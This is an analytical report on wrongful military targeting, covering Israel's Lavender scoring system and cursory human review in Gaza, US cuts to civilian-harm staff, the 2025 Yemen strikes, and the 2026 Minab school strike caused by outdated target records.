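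The pressure may have started at the top. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, reportedly told the cabinet that the army had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi replied that these were the approved targets. Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to flatten buildings and bomb whatever he had. Anadolu Agency, Turkey's state news agency, relays this exchange in *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), crediting a +972 investigation, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026). Halevi's figure is consistent with the army's public count of 2,687 by the fifth day, but that does not confirm the exchange.

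Even if the exchange is accurate, the figure of 5,000 was a complaint that the total was too low, not a quota, and there is no published evidence that anyone turned it into an order. Other large numbers in the story were not quotas either. In a 2021 book quoted in Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare*, Yossi Sariel, a commander of Unit 8200, imagined that technology might produce 80,000 targets before a war and 1,500 new ones on each day of it. Kochavi's figure of 100 a day described output.

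The Phoenix Program gave its offices a monthly quota, but no form, order or witness showing a comparable quota has emerged from Gaza. The testimony supports a looser numerical goal, in which staff expected credit for producing more targets but nobody had told them how many to produce. An analyst working this way can drop a doubtful target without having to replace it, but is always expected to produce more, while an analyst with a quota of 20 can stop at 20.

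In earlier wars, the army would eventually have run out of listed targets under such pressure. By 2023 it could generate targets faster than it attacked them, the officer in charge of the target bank told the Jerusalem Post.

### How Lavender scored people

In *‘Lavender’*, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) gave the first detailed account of the other system. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. +972 shared its material with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's report is not independent confirmation. The Washington Post did its own interviews, which support the main points.

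According to these accounts, the army first gave the software data about people it already believed to be members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and the software identified characteristics that those people tended to share. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same characteristics and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appearing in captured Hamas files, or often changing phone numbers and addresses raised a person's score.

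One officer told Abraham that the people who compiled the training data had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and so had included civil defence workers. Software trained on that data would give other civil defence workers high scores.

The war probably made some of the clues less useful. By late November 2023 about 1.7 million people in Gaza had fled their homes, and many of them had presumably changed addresses and shared or replaced phones. Behaviour that might once have suggested a militant in hiding had become ordinary. The army may have adjusted the scoring for this, but it has not said so.

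A score doesn't put anyone on a list until somebody chooses a threshold. Suppose that 10,000 people score 90 or above and 5 per cent of them are not militants, that another 12,000 score in the 80s and 20 per cent are not militants, and that 20,000 more score in the 70s and 60 per cent are not. All these figures are invented, but the pattern is what one would expect if the scores mean anything at all:

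| Threshold | Names on the list | People wrongly listed | Share of the list that is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 80 | 22,000 | 2,900 | 13% |
| 70 | 42,000 | 14,900 | 35% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 makes the list about four times as long and puts 30 times as many people on it by mistake, even though the software is no less accurate. Sylvia (2025), in *The Israeli Military’s Use of AI in Gaza*, argues more generally that a low enough threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

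At its peak, Lavender's list held about 37,000 names. Abraham's sources said the total changed with the definition of a Hamas operative, and that under a broad definition the software flagged police officers and civil defence workers. One said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, they lowered the threshold for attack, and linked this to the shouting for more targets. Another described adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system without consulting anyone senior, because the number of attacks had fallen.

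This is the most direct evidence from Gaza that a demand for numbers produced errors, but it is one person's recollection, and the army has released no record of thresholds or of who changed them. An officer using Lavender could reportedly make up a shortfall just by accepting a lower score, whereas a district chief in Vietnam who was short of his quota needed informers, patrols or a nearby battle.

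### What the accuracy check measured

Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender's output. They found that Lavender had correctly identified about 90 per cent as linked to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. After that, the army let officers adopt the software's lists without examining the underlying data for each name.

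Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but chance alone makes this figure uncertain. If the sample had 300 names, the true number could reasonably be between about 2,400 and 5,000.

The sample could show roughly how often the checkers agreed with the software at the threshold the army was using that day. Names added at a lower threshold would probably have been wrong more often, as in the invented example above. If the army drew the sample while the list was short, the 10 per cent figure would understate the error rate for the list at its longest.

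The checkers also could not ask the people concerned. They presumably compared each name with other intelligence, some of which Lavender may have used as well. If a file still listed a man as a Hamas fighter after he left the group in 2019, the software and the checker could both have made the same mistake. Part of this check may therefore have been circular, like the one before the Belgrade bombing.

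Hamas ran Gaza's ministries, police and schools as well as an armed wing, so a link to Hamas does not by itself make a person a lawful target. Some of the 90 per cent counted as correct may have been civilians with a genuine link. The figure of 3,700 is an estimate of how many people were wrongly listed, not how many were wrongly killed. The army did not attack everyone on the list, and some analysts did further work before a strike.

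### Twenty seconds or five hours

Some did very little. One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man, since a woman's name had to be a mistake. He felt that he contributed nothing beyond "being a stamp of approval", as Arab News quotes him. Another preferred the software's judgement to that of grieving soldiers, saying that "the machine did it coldly". (Psychologists have studied in experiments how readily people defer to machines.)

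The Washington Post found a wider range of review times for suggestions from the Gospel and Lavender, from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army reduced the human-derived intelligence it required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, which a person familiar with the process described to the Post as cutting "the work in half". Some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without any confirmation, and at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male.

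These accounts could all be true, since different units worked in different ways and a 20-second look may have been the last step for a name that somebody else had already examined. But checking a target's sex can't catch a man who was listed by mistake. If 3,700 people were on the list by mistake and nearly all were men, nearly all would have passed.

At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At five hours per name, the list would take 185,000 hours. The army's target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock early in the war. If all of them had worked 12 hours a day only on these five-hour reviews, they could have covered about 10,000 names in the first two weeks and finished the list in 51 days. A careful review of the whole list was just about possible, but it would have meant bombing fewer people in October,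 and the actual review was cursory largely because commanders wanted results sooner.

### Following a man home

To attack someone on the list, the army also had to know where he was. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a tool called "Where's Daddy?" that purportedly detects when a person has reached a particular place, often the family home. According to The Conversation's summary of the reported sequence, Lavender identifies a man, then the tool tracks him and alerts the army when he gets home, often to his family. Abraham's sources said that homes were easier to find and bomb than military positions, and that they had attacked many people at home.

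Such a strike depends on three records: that the man is a fighter, that this is his home, and that he is inside. The first may be wrong because he has left the group. One soldier told the Post that some of the troops had worried about this, because nobody was confirming whether people were still active members. The second may be wrong because his family has fled or somebody else has moved in. The third can go out of date within a couple of hours if he leaves.

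Suppose the man's phone reaches his building at nine, triggering an alert. Officers approve the strike at midnight, and an aircraft drops the bomb at two. If he left at eleven to sleep somewhere else, the bomb kills his wife and children but not him. Everything in his file may be correct except his location, which is five hours old. This is still wrongful targeting, because he was not where the attacker's records placed him. The alert had become a second kind of stale record, which even a daily review of the database could not catch. Someone would have to check his location again just before the strike.

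Officers told Abraham that there were delays between the alert and the attack, and that in some cases the bomb killed a family when the target was not at home. A strike on an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood on 10 October 2023 killed 40 people, most of them women and children. Amnesty found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was not there at the time. It is unclear whether the army had tracked him, and his flat may simply have been in the old target bank.

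The tracking also appears to have depended on phones, which may not be where their owners are because they can be left in a drawer or carried by a relative. In the release *Gaza*, Human Rights Watch judged phone location data too inexact for decisions of this kind.

### The army's reply

The IDF rejects most of this account. In its reply to the Guardian in April 2024, it said that it had no AI system for identifying "terrorist operatives" or predicting who might be one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

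Its longer explanation adds that both tools work on intelligence that analysts have already gathered and assessed, and that a suggestion from either may not be the sole basis for a target. The army says that analysts must investigate each one independently, that a different officer decides whether to strike, and that the tools make errors less likely. It kept to this position in 2026, telling the press after the release of the film *NAZA* that trained people, not AI, made the decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*.

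Two Israeli legal scholars, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, support part of this. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), they say the tools are used at a very preliminary stage, and legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room". But Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, also told the Post that the technology was a game-changer for pace but not, he thought, for quality.

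Much of the dispute arises because the army mostly describes what its procedures require, whereas the officers describe what people did in the first weeks of the war. The army could have required an analyst to examine each suggestion, and the analyst could still have spent only 20 seconds on it. The army also claims that nobody used Lavender as the sole basis for a strike. It could easily support this with records of the reviews, but it has not published any.

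The army's account of Lavender contradicts that of three people familiar with it, who told the Post that it estimated how likely a person was to be a militant, which is a prediction. In November 2023 the army announced that the Gospel "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", but by 2024 it was insisting that the tools could not generate targets on their own. Both statements can be literally true, since a person still had to approve the result, but the emphasis changed after the criticism began.

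The critics may exaggerate too. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* advised caution about what the systems could do, given the secrecy and the amount of false information about the war. Armies and journalists can both have reasons to overstate what software can do.

### Deaths by mistake and deaths the army accepted

Many civilians would have died even if the target list had contained no errors, because the army also raised the number of bystanders it was prepared to kill. Mimran said that in 2014 the acceptable number was one civilian for a high-level militant. According to Firstpost's summary of the New York Times investigation, in October 2023 the army allowed mid-ranking officers to order strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians, including strikes on junior militants at home. It tightened the rules from November.

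Officers told +972 Magazine that they worked under a system of grades, and that a general directive of "Collateral Damage 5" allowed them to strike every target with five or fewer expected civilian deaths on file. The army denies working by category and says that a commander weighs each strike individually. According to The Forward, it did tell the New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement, but maintained that its methods were lawful.

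The Forward also describes a strike that killed a senior Islamic Jihad commander and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. The army had identified the right man. He had escaped an attempt in 2014 after a warning meant to protect civilians, and this time there was no warning. The 20 relatives' deaths should be counted separately from those of a family whose father had never been a militant.

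Suppose that an air force bombs 1,000 homes to kill one man in each, that 100 of the men are on the list by mistake, and that every strike also kills five civilian bystanders. The strikes kill 5,100 civilians in total. Misidentification accounts for 600 of them, the 100 men and the 500 people killed with them. The other 4,500 died in strikes that killed actual militants. Removing every error from the list would save about one in eight of the civilians. Reducing the average number of bystanders killed per strike from five to one would save 4,000, even if the list kept all its errors.

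The two causes also reinforce each other. When an army accepts more deaths around each target, more people die when it misidentifies someone, and its target list can grow to include junior men whose homes it would once have spared.

A strike can also kill more people than its file predicted. The Post described a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza in which analysts used a crude formula to estimate how many people were inside. They divided the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the building was marked green and its file could go to a commander.

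In a district of 8,000 people where 1,600 phones were active, the formula would estimate that 20 per cent of residents were still there. A block that normally held 40 people would then count as holding eight, even if none of its families had left. The method also missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat. These errors in estimating harm could lead to the deaths of people around a correctly chosen target.

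The published totals cannot be divided into mistakes and accepted deaths without knowing whom the army meant to hit in each case and what its file predicted. By 23 November 2023, authorities in Gaza had counted 14,800 dead, including about 6,000 children and 4,000 women, and the army estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants. Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, a figure the New York Times used to show the effect of the looser rules, according to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*.

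### Investigations and legal judgements

The army's own inquiries have not supplied that information. Its fact-finding body had reviewed about 150 "exceptional operational incidents" by August 2026, according to i24NEWS's *IDF investigates 5 incidents in which civilians were killed during Gaza war* (2026). The army had struck 100 times as many targets in the first 35 days. Israel National News' *IDF releases findings in 5 major Gaza incidents* (2026) reports that the army published conclusions on five cases that month and ordered criminal investigations in two of them. The cases included the attack on aid workers from the charity World Central Kitchen and the death of Hind Rajab, a young girl whose family's car came under fire. Reviews of the best-known incidents can establish what went wrong in each, but not the error rate for a list of thousands of targets.

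In *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended*, Owen (2026) counts two soldiers convicted of harming Palestinians since October 2023 and calls the high-profile inquiries a smokescreen.

Outside lawyers and researchers have gone further than the army's investigators. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), discuss an analysis that finds that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel argues that the software helped make mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. Both conclusions rely on testimony about the system because the army has not opened it to inspection.

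The scores create a legal difficulty that was absent in Belgrade. Additional Protocol I, which Israel has not joined, presumes that people, like buildings, are civilian when there is doubt, and a score of 80 out of 100 makes that doubt explicit. The law sets no threshold below which doubt can be ignored, and the army has never said what threshold it used.

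## The US civilian-protection staff, 2022 to 2026: built up, then cut

In Gaza, the Israeli army shortened its checks on targets after the war began. The Pentagon set out to check targets more carefully in 2022 and hired specialists in preventing civilian deaths. In 2025 it began to remove about 90 per cent of them, around the time it launched a heavy bombing campaign in Yemen. This reversal is the closest available thing to an experiment on less thorough target review, but it is not a good one because too much else changed at the same time.

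### What the staff were for

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm in January 2022, a month after the New York Times published the military's files on civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. That August he released the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by September 2025. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), evaluated the plan in detail.

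Under the plan, the military's major commands got their own specialists. By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, whose author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that campaigns for such posts. In April 2023 the Army opened the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had already required by law, to support the commands, help write doctrine and do research. In December 2023 the Pentagon issued Instruction 3000.17, a standing order that requires commands to assess reports of civilian harm using a common method and to keep staff ready to do so.

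Before a strike, the teams helped commanders verify that targets were military and helped compile no-strike lists, according to *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026). The teams also pointed out where civilians were concentrated and suggested smaller or more precise weapons. "Civilian environment" teams mapped where people lived and which buildings and services they depended on. "Red teams" challenged the planners' assumptions, including their identification of a target.

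In the hypothetical case of the truck workshop that had become a clinic, both could have helped. Someone mapping the town's health services would not rely on the target folder, so they might find the clinic even though its target record listed it as a workshop. A red team might ask when anyone had last seen a truck there. The reviewers had no such independent source of information before the Belgrade bombing.

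After a strike, assessment cells collected reports of harm, including those from outside the military, and looked for patterns. A new database was supposed to store the results so that commands could learn from each other's mistakes. Reviews of the strikes in Iraq and Syria had produced few such lessons.

Much of this was unfinished when the cuts came. In February 2025 the inspector general's staff judged seven of the 11 objectives mostly complete and four partly complete. Only three of ten commands could show that they had even partly worked the civilian environment into their war plans. Most had set up assessment cells, but few had practised using them. People who tested the database found it unusable. The Joint Staff had not set a standard for how certain an officer must be of a target's identity before attacking.

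The no-strike list was also out of date, according to Wes Bryant, a former Air Force targeting specialist who led the centre's work on assessing civilian harm. Associated Press' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* reports him saying that this was well known in the Pentagon. The centre had been discussing an update, but Bryant said the work stopped after the cuts.

### Who went, and when

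The figure for the centre comes from its unreleased annual report, which a source shared with The Intercept (2026: *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*). A letter published by Senator Luján's office (2026) describes the closure at Joint Special Operations Command, which oversees Delta Force and other secret units.

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
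| --- | --- | --- |
| All civilian-harm specialists | more than 160 (end of 2024) | about 10 per cent of that |
| Center of Excellence | 40 (January 2025) | 9 (end of 2025) |
| Central Command, which covers the Middle East | 10 | 1 |
| Joint Special Operations Command | a dedicated office | none |

According to the letter, the Pentagon also took civilian-harm specialists off the teams that developed targets. This may matter more for wrongful targeting than the totals, because the specialists could question a record before it became a target.

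Sources date the cuts differently because the Pentagon never announced any. In February 2025, soon after Pete Hegseth became defense secretary, the acting head of policy and the Army secretary separately sent him proposals to abolish the centre or shrink it drastically. The Army also wanted to cancel the plan and the instruction. Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April 2026, but his subordinates had long since begun acting on the proposals.

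The cuts began by March 2025 and took about six months. One command told the inspector general that it had cut most of its team by March, and Bryant says the centre has been "a shell on paper" since that month. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre, and in June it proposed a budget that eliminated posts across the commands. The centre's report describes gradual reductions and closures up to the end of September.

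In 2026 the remaining staff were short of money. Congress provided $11.6 million for the year, but the Pentagon had estimated in 2024 that the plan needed $72.8 million. Just Security found no dedicated funding in the 2027 budget request.

In March 2026 a Central Command spokesman denied that only one person was left on its civilian-protection team. In May Senator Mark Kelly asked the commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, whether the team had gone from ten to one, and Cooper answered "Yes, sir", according to the transcript from Kelly's office (*In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*).

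### The case for the cuts, and the objections

Hegseth made "lethality" a top priority, according to Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026), published by the investigative newsroom ProPublica. He also saw the programme as "woke", according to Raw Story's *‘Bombs away!’ Hegseth axed program that kept troops from killing civilians* (2026), which summarises a later ProPublica investigation. Neither view bears much on whether the staff were useful.

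Cooper made a better argument. He told Kelly that protecting civilians had become part of the command's culture, that dozens if not hundreds of people took part in it, and that the nine who had left the team now did related work elsewhere in the command. The ten specialists had never done all the work themselves, since other officers still had to check the no-strike list and estimate the harm to civilians. But when the work is spread across so many people, it may not be anyone's main job, and outsiders cannot check what the nine now do.

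The same hearing gave some reason for doubt. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked whether the command had investigated press reports that bombs had hit 22 schools and several hospitals in Iran. "We have not," Cooper replied, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) transcript. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend on the reports and had matched only the school in Minab to a US strike. A weekend is very little time to check that many sites that investigators could not visit.

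Software may replace some of the lost labour. The centre's remaining staff helped build an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time for a civilian assessment by 97 per cent during an Army exercise. At that rate, one analyst could produce as many assessments as 33 had before. The Intercept does not report whether the faster assessments were as accurate, or who keeps the underlying data up to date.

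Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, including General Erik Kurilla, who then led Central Command and was about to direct the bombing of Yemen. Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands later warned the inspector general that misidentified targets waste munitions, damage alliances and prolong wars. This testimony is strong because commanders who want to strike quickly have little reason to defend a layer of review unless they find it useful.

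Bryant goes further, telling The Intercept that the centre survives only so that leaders can claim to be obeying the law (*Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger*, 2026). He called the inspector general's evaluation "whitewashed" for describing a deliberate shutdown as stalled progress. Bryant lost his job after objecting to the cuts, so he has a grievance, but the staffing figures mostly support his account. His claim that the programme now exists "entirely on paper" is slightly overstated, since several Army units have asked to use the new assistant.

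### What the law still requires

The Pentagon cannot lawfully close the whole programme by itself. Since 2018 Congress has required a senior civilian official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. A second law requires the defense secretary to operate the centre and sets out nine purposes for it.

Elbridge Colby, the head of policy, replied to the inspector general in December 2025 that the Pentagon complied with both laws because it had named the official and the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The inspector general disagreed, noting that the official and the centre have specific duties, and that the centre was supposed to use the cancelled database for three of its nine purposes.

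The inspector general said only that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own policy. On the day the report came out, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army secretary, "You are in violation of the law right now". In July 2026 ten members of Congress sent Hegseth a letter citing the report, according to *Gillibrand, Colleagues Press Hegseth On Pentagon Gutting Civilian Protection Efforts* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office.

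By August the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (ProPublica, 2026). But in September it sent no delegation to a NATO-hosted meeting of a civilian-protection group that the United States had co-founded, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

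### Yemen, spring 2025

From 15 March to 6 May 2025, the United States bombed Yemen's Houthi movement, which had been attacking ships in the Red Sea, in a campaign it called Operation Rough Rider. Several groups counted the civilian dead, and most of them had also counted deaths from earlier US strikes, so the tolls can be compared.

The Yemen Data Project recorded 339 US strikes. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) draws on site visits and 59 interviews. The Guardian reported Airwars' figures. The official count for 2025 is in the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department). Singh and Ali (2026) give the figure for 2024.

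| Who counted | Civilians killed in earlier US strikes | Civilians killed in Rough Rider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yemen Data Project | 21 (12 months under President Biden) | 238 |
| Mwatana | 5 (December 2023 to January 2025) | 208 |
| Airwars | 258 (2002 to 2024) | 224 |
| Pentagon | 2 (all US operations worldwide, 2024) | 153 |

The official figure covers only three strikes, and in February 2026 Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents. Its investigators did not visit the three sites or interview witnesses, because the areas were contested. All four counts still show that Rough Rider was far deadlier for civilians than the campaign before it.

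It also involved more strikes, though sources disagree about how many more. The Yemen Data Project says only that the 339 strikes exceeded the total for Biden's year-long campaign. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Trump launched two to three times as many as Biden. The same article gives 930 strikes for the Biden period, which is consistent with the other two claims only if the sources define a strike differently.

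If Rough Rider had three times as many strikes as the earlier campaign, its average strike killed about four times as many civilians, by the Yemen Data Project's count of deaths. If the two campaigns had nearly the same number of strikes, its average strike killed about 11 times as many. In either case, the number of strikes can't explain the whole increase in civilian deaths.

Two strikes account for much of the rest. By the official count, 80 people died at the Ras Isa fuel port on 17 April and 68 near Saada on 28 April. (The department's text says 47 died near Saada and 68 were injured, but its total is correct only if 68 died and 47 were injured.) Without these two strikes, the Yemen Data Project's total falls to about 90, and the average remaining strike was between one and a half and four times as deadly as before.

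The *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, from Senator Reed's office, calls the Yemen strikes the deadliest US civilian casualty incidents in decades until Minab. That ranking leaves out Tokhar, Syria, where the New York Times found that more than 120 people died in 2016.

The Americans meant to hit the port at Ras Isa, so the strike was not wrongful targeting, whether or not it was lawful. More careful staff might have urged commanders to strike when fewer workers were there, but they would have had no mistaken record to correct.

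The Saada strike may have been a targeting error. The bombs hit a detention centre for migrants, the kind of site a civilian environment team should map. Amnesty International USA presents the strike as a consequence of the weakened safeguards, but the Pentagon's report does not state what the planners believed the building was. They may have relied on an old record, a mistake that better checking could have prevented. They may have been aiming at something nearby, in which case better checking could perhaps have helped. Or they may have known about the detainees and attacked anyway, which would have been a decision to accept the deaths, not an error.

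The targets and the rules had changed too. The new campaign expressly aimed to eliminate the Houthi leadership and organisation, according to UCDP's *United Kingdom, United States of America*, an entry in a Swedish database of armed conflicts. Leaders tend to live and work in towns, so attacks on them endanger more civilians than attacks on launchers in the desert. Current and former officials told Allam that the administration had also let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force and had broadened the categories of permitted targets. Either change could have raised the death toll even with all 160 specialists in place.

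The bombing began in the same month that one command reported it had largely disbanded its team, but other cuts came later. Nobody has published how many of Central Command's ten specialists were still at work on 28 April, or whether any of them saw the target at Saada.

### How strong the evidence is

The casualty figures are weak evidence that cutting the staff led to more errors. Most of the known deaths came from two strikes, one of which hit its intended target, and at least three other things changed at the same time. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) makes a similar argument about Minab, listing civilian-protection teams among the safeguards that appear to have broken down.

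The period before the cuts is also a weak baseline, because the specialists were close to full strength for only a few months and most commands had not carried out strikes recently. GAO's *Civilian Harm* reported in 2024 that officials did not know what would count as improvement. GAO recommended that the Pentagon set measures of the plan's effect, but the Pentagon refused. When Hegseth arrived, it therefore had no agreed way to show that the staff were worth keeping.

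No public record shows which targets these specialists questioned or how often they were right, though that would be the most useful evidence. The centre contributed to a study of the lessons of Rough Rider, but the study is classified. Bryant calls the centre's part in it "nominal", and a serving official told the Intercept that the centre was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the strikes.

The evidence for the teams is therefore mainly how they worked and what the commanders who used them thought of them. Both are good reasons to expect fewer errors, particularly where the target folder is out of date and a specialist has another source, but neither can be used to estimate how many errors the teams would prevent.

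Even at full strength, the team was also too small to look closely at every target in a large war. US forces used 13,629 munitions against Iran, by Cooper's count, or more than 1,300 for each member of a ten-person team. Correcting the no-strike list takes less work per target, because one correction protects a building in every later plan, but staff have to make the correction before planners draw up their target lists.

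## Minab, 2026: a school recorded as a naval base

The US apparently never made this kind of correction to its records of a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles destroyed the school during the morning session and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US records still described the building as part of a naval base belonging to the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces separate from the regular army.

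Anyone can check the satellite images of the school, but nearly everything known about the US military's decisions comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

### The morning of the strike

The school was called Shajareh Tayyebeh, or "Good Tree". A teachers' union representative said in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* that it was one of more than 30 schools of that name for families close to the Guard or other state bodies. Some pupils were the children of officers on the base next door, and others came from the town.

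The air strikes began at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to US officials cited in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). When the school's staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they phoned parents to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives aged six and seven, who said their own father was on his way. Ten minutes later, he was at the supermarket when he heard the explosions, which the provincial governor said happened at 10.45.

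In March, Just Security reported a different sequence, in which the principal moved the pupils to a prayer room and telephoned parents after the first missile hit, and a second missile then struck the room. A pause that long would have given someone time to reconsider before the next missile. In the Associated Press's later account, which relies partly on people in direct contact with the families, the calls went out before anything hit Minab. That account is probably more reliable, though staff may have made calls at both times.

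The number of missiles that hit the school is also uncertain. Just Security counted three on the school's compound. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that a September Bloomberg investigation counted two on the school and its grounds. The Associated Press could not establish a number. Across the whole site, Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, and Human Rights Watch's *Annotated satellite image* (2026) marks at least eight points of impact.

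The counts of the dead differ less than they first appear to. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the prosecutor's figure, and two of the early figures come from Michigan Public (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

| Who counted | Killed | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minab prosecutor, final count | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child |
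| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 identified by name, of whom 123 were children |
| Iranian state media | 168, or 182 | Some reports take 168 as the total, others as the children alone, with 14 teachers in addition |
| Michigan Public, March | at least 165 | Early figure |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, March | at least 175 | Early figure |

The two lowest counts are the most credible. Airwars spent months matching names to public evidence, and the prosecutor works for a government that had used the number 168 in its propaganda and had no obvious reason to lower it. Shajareh Tayyebeh taught boys and girls separately in one building, though many news reports call it a girls' school. Of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list, 73 were boys.

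The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. A video that CNN traced to a nearby building site shows what experts identified as a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base, with smoke already rising from the direction of the school. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore report in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. Browne and Boxerman (2026) concluded in *Analysis suggests school was hit amid U.S. strikes on Iranian naval base* that a precision strike damaged the school while others were hitting the base. The missile that hit the school was therefore probably aimed at that building.

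### Ten years of changes to one building

The table combines CNN's study of the satellite images with Bloomberg's, as Erfan summarises it.

| Date | What had changed | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | The school building and the base are in one compound | Cohen and colleagues |
| 2016 | A fence divides them, and the school has its own entrance | Cohen and colleagues |
| 2017 | The dividing walls and separate entrances appear complete | Erfan |
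| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings are visible from above | Erfan |
| 2019 | A US analyst notices the changes and records them | Erfan |
| December 2025 | Dozens of people are in the courtyard, apparently playing | Cohen and colleagues |

By 2026 the record was about ten years out of date. It may once have been right, if the Guard used the building before the school did, as most accounts say. It was still right about the rest of the compound, which the Guard's navy had never left. This error was harder to catch than the one in the hypothetical case, where a truck workshop had become a clinic, because an officer who glanced at the file and assumed the site was still a naval base would have been right about every building except the school.

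US doctrine is supposed to deal with this by giving each building its own entry. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had labelled the school building itself as a military target. None of the published accounts explains whether an analyst had examined the building and recorded it as having a military function, or whether it had been given the same label as the base around it.

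The analyst's 2019 note is the most troubling part of the history because someone in the US government had identified the building as a school almost seven years before the strike. The note went into a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the officers who built the strike list did not see it. A US official told the Associated Press that too few intelligence and military staff knew of the discovery, and that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school. CNN and Bloomberg give similar accounts. All three reports rely on unnamed officials, some of whom may be the same people.

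Much the same thing had happened before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when a 1997 CIA report gave the embassy's correct address but nobody copied it into a database. It is not known whether the 2019 analyst sent a change request to the office responsible for the school's record. If the analyst did, somebody at another office failed to act on it. Otherwise, the analyst may have thought that making the note was enough.

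The information was also easy to find outside the government. Reuters found that the school had run a colourful website for years. An internet search for schools in Minab would have been an easy way to check the target, but someone looking only at an entry for a naval base would have had little reason to do one.

### The rush to update the files

Reuters (2026) reported in March that it was unclear how old data came to be used in the strike. CNN published a fuller explanation on 7 July, based on three unnamed sources. The most detailed retelling is *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, published by the Turkish news site Harici.

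Before the war, intelligence analysts were under heavy pressure to update thousands of target records. They could not update them all, so they prioritized targets that moved and were likely to be hit first, and sites that posed an immediate threat to US forces. Fixed sites were a lower priority. The entry for the naval base in Minab was one of several that analysts did not reach, and some of the information in these entries was more than ten years old.

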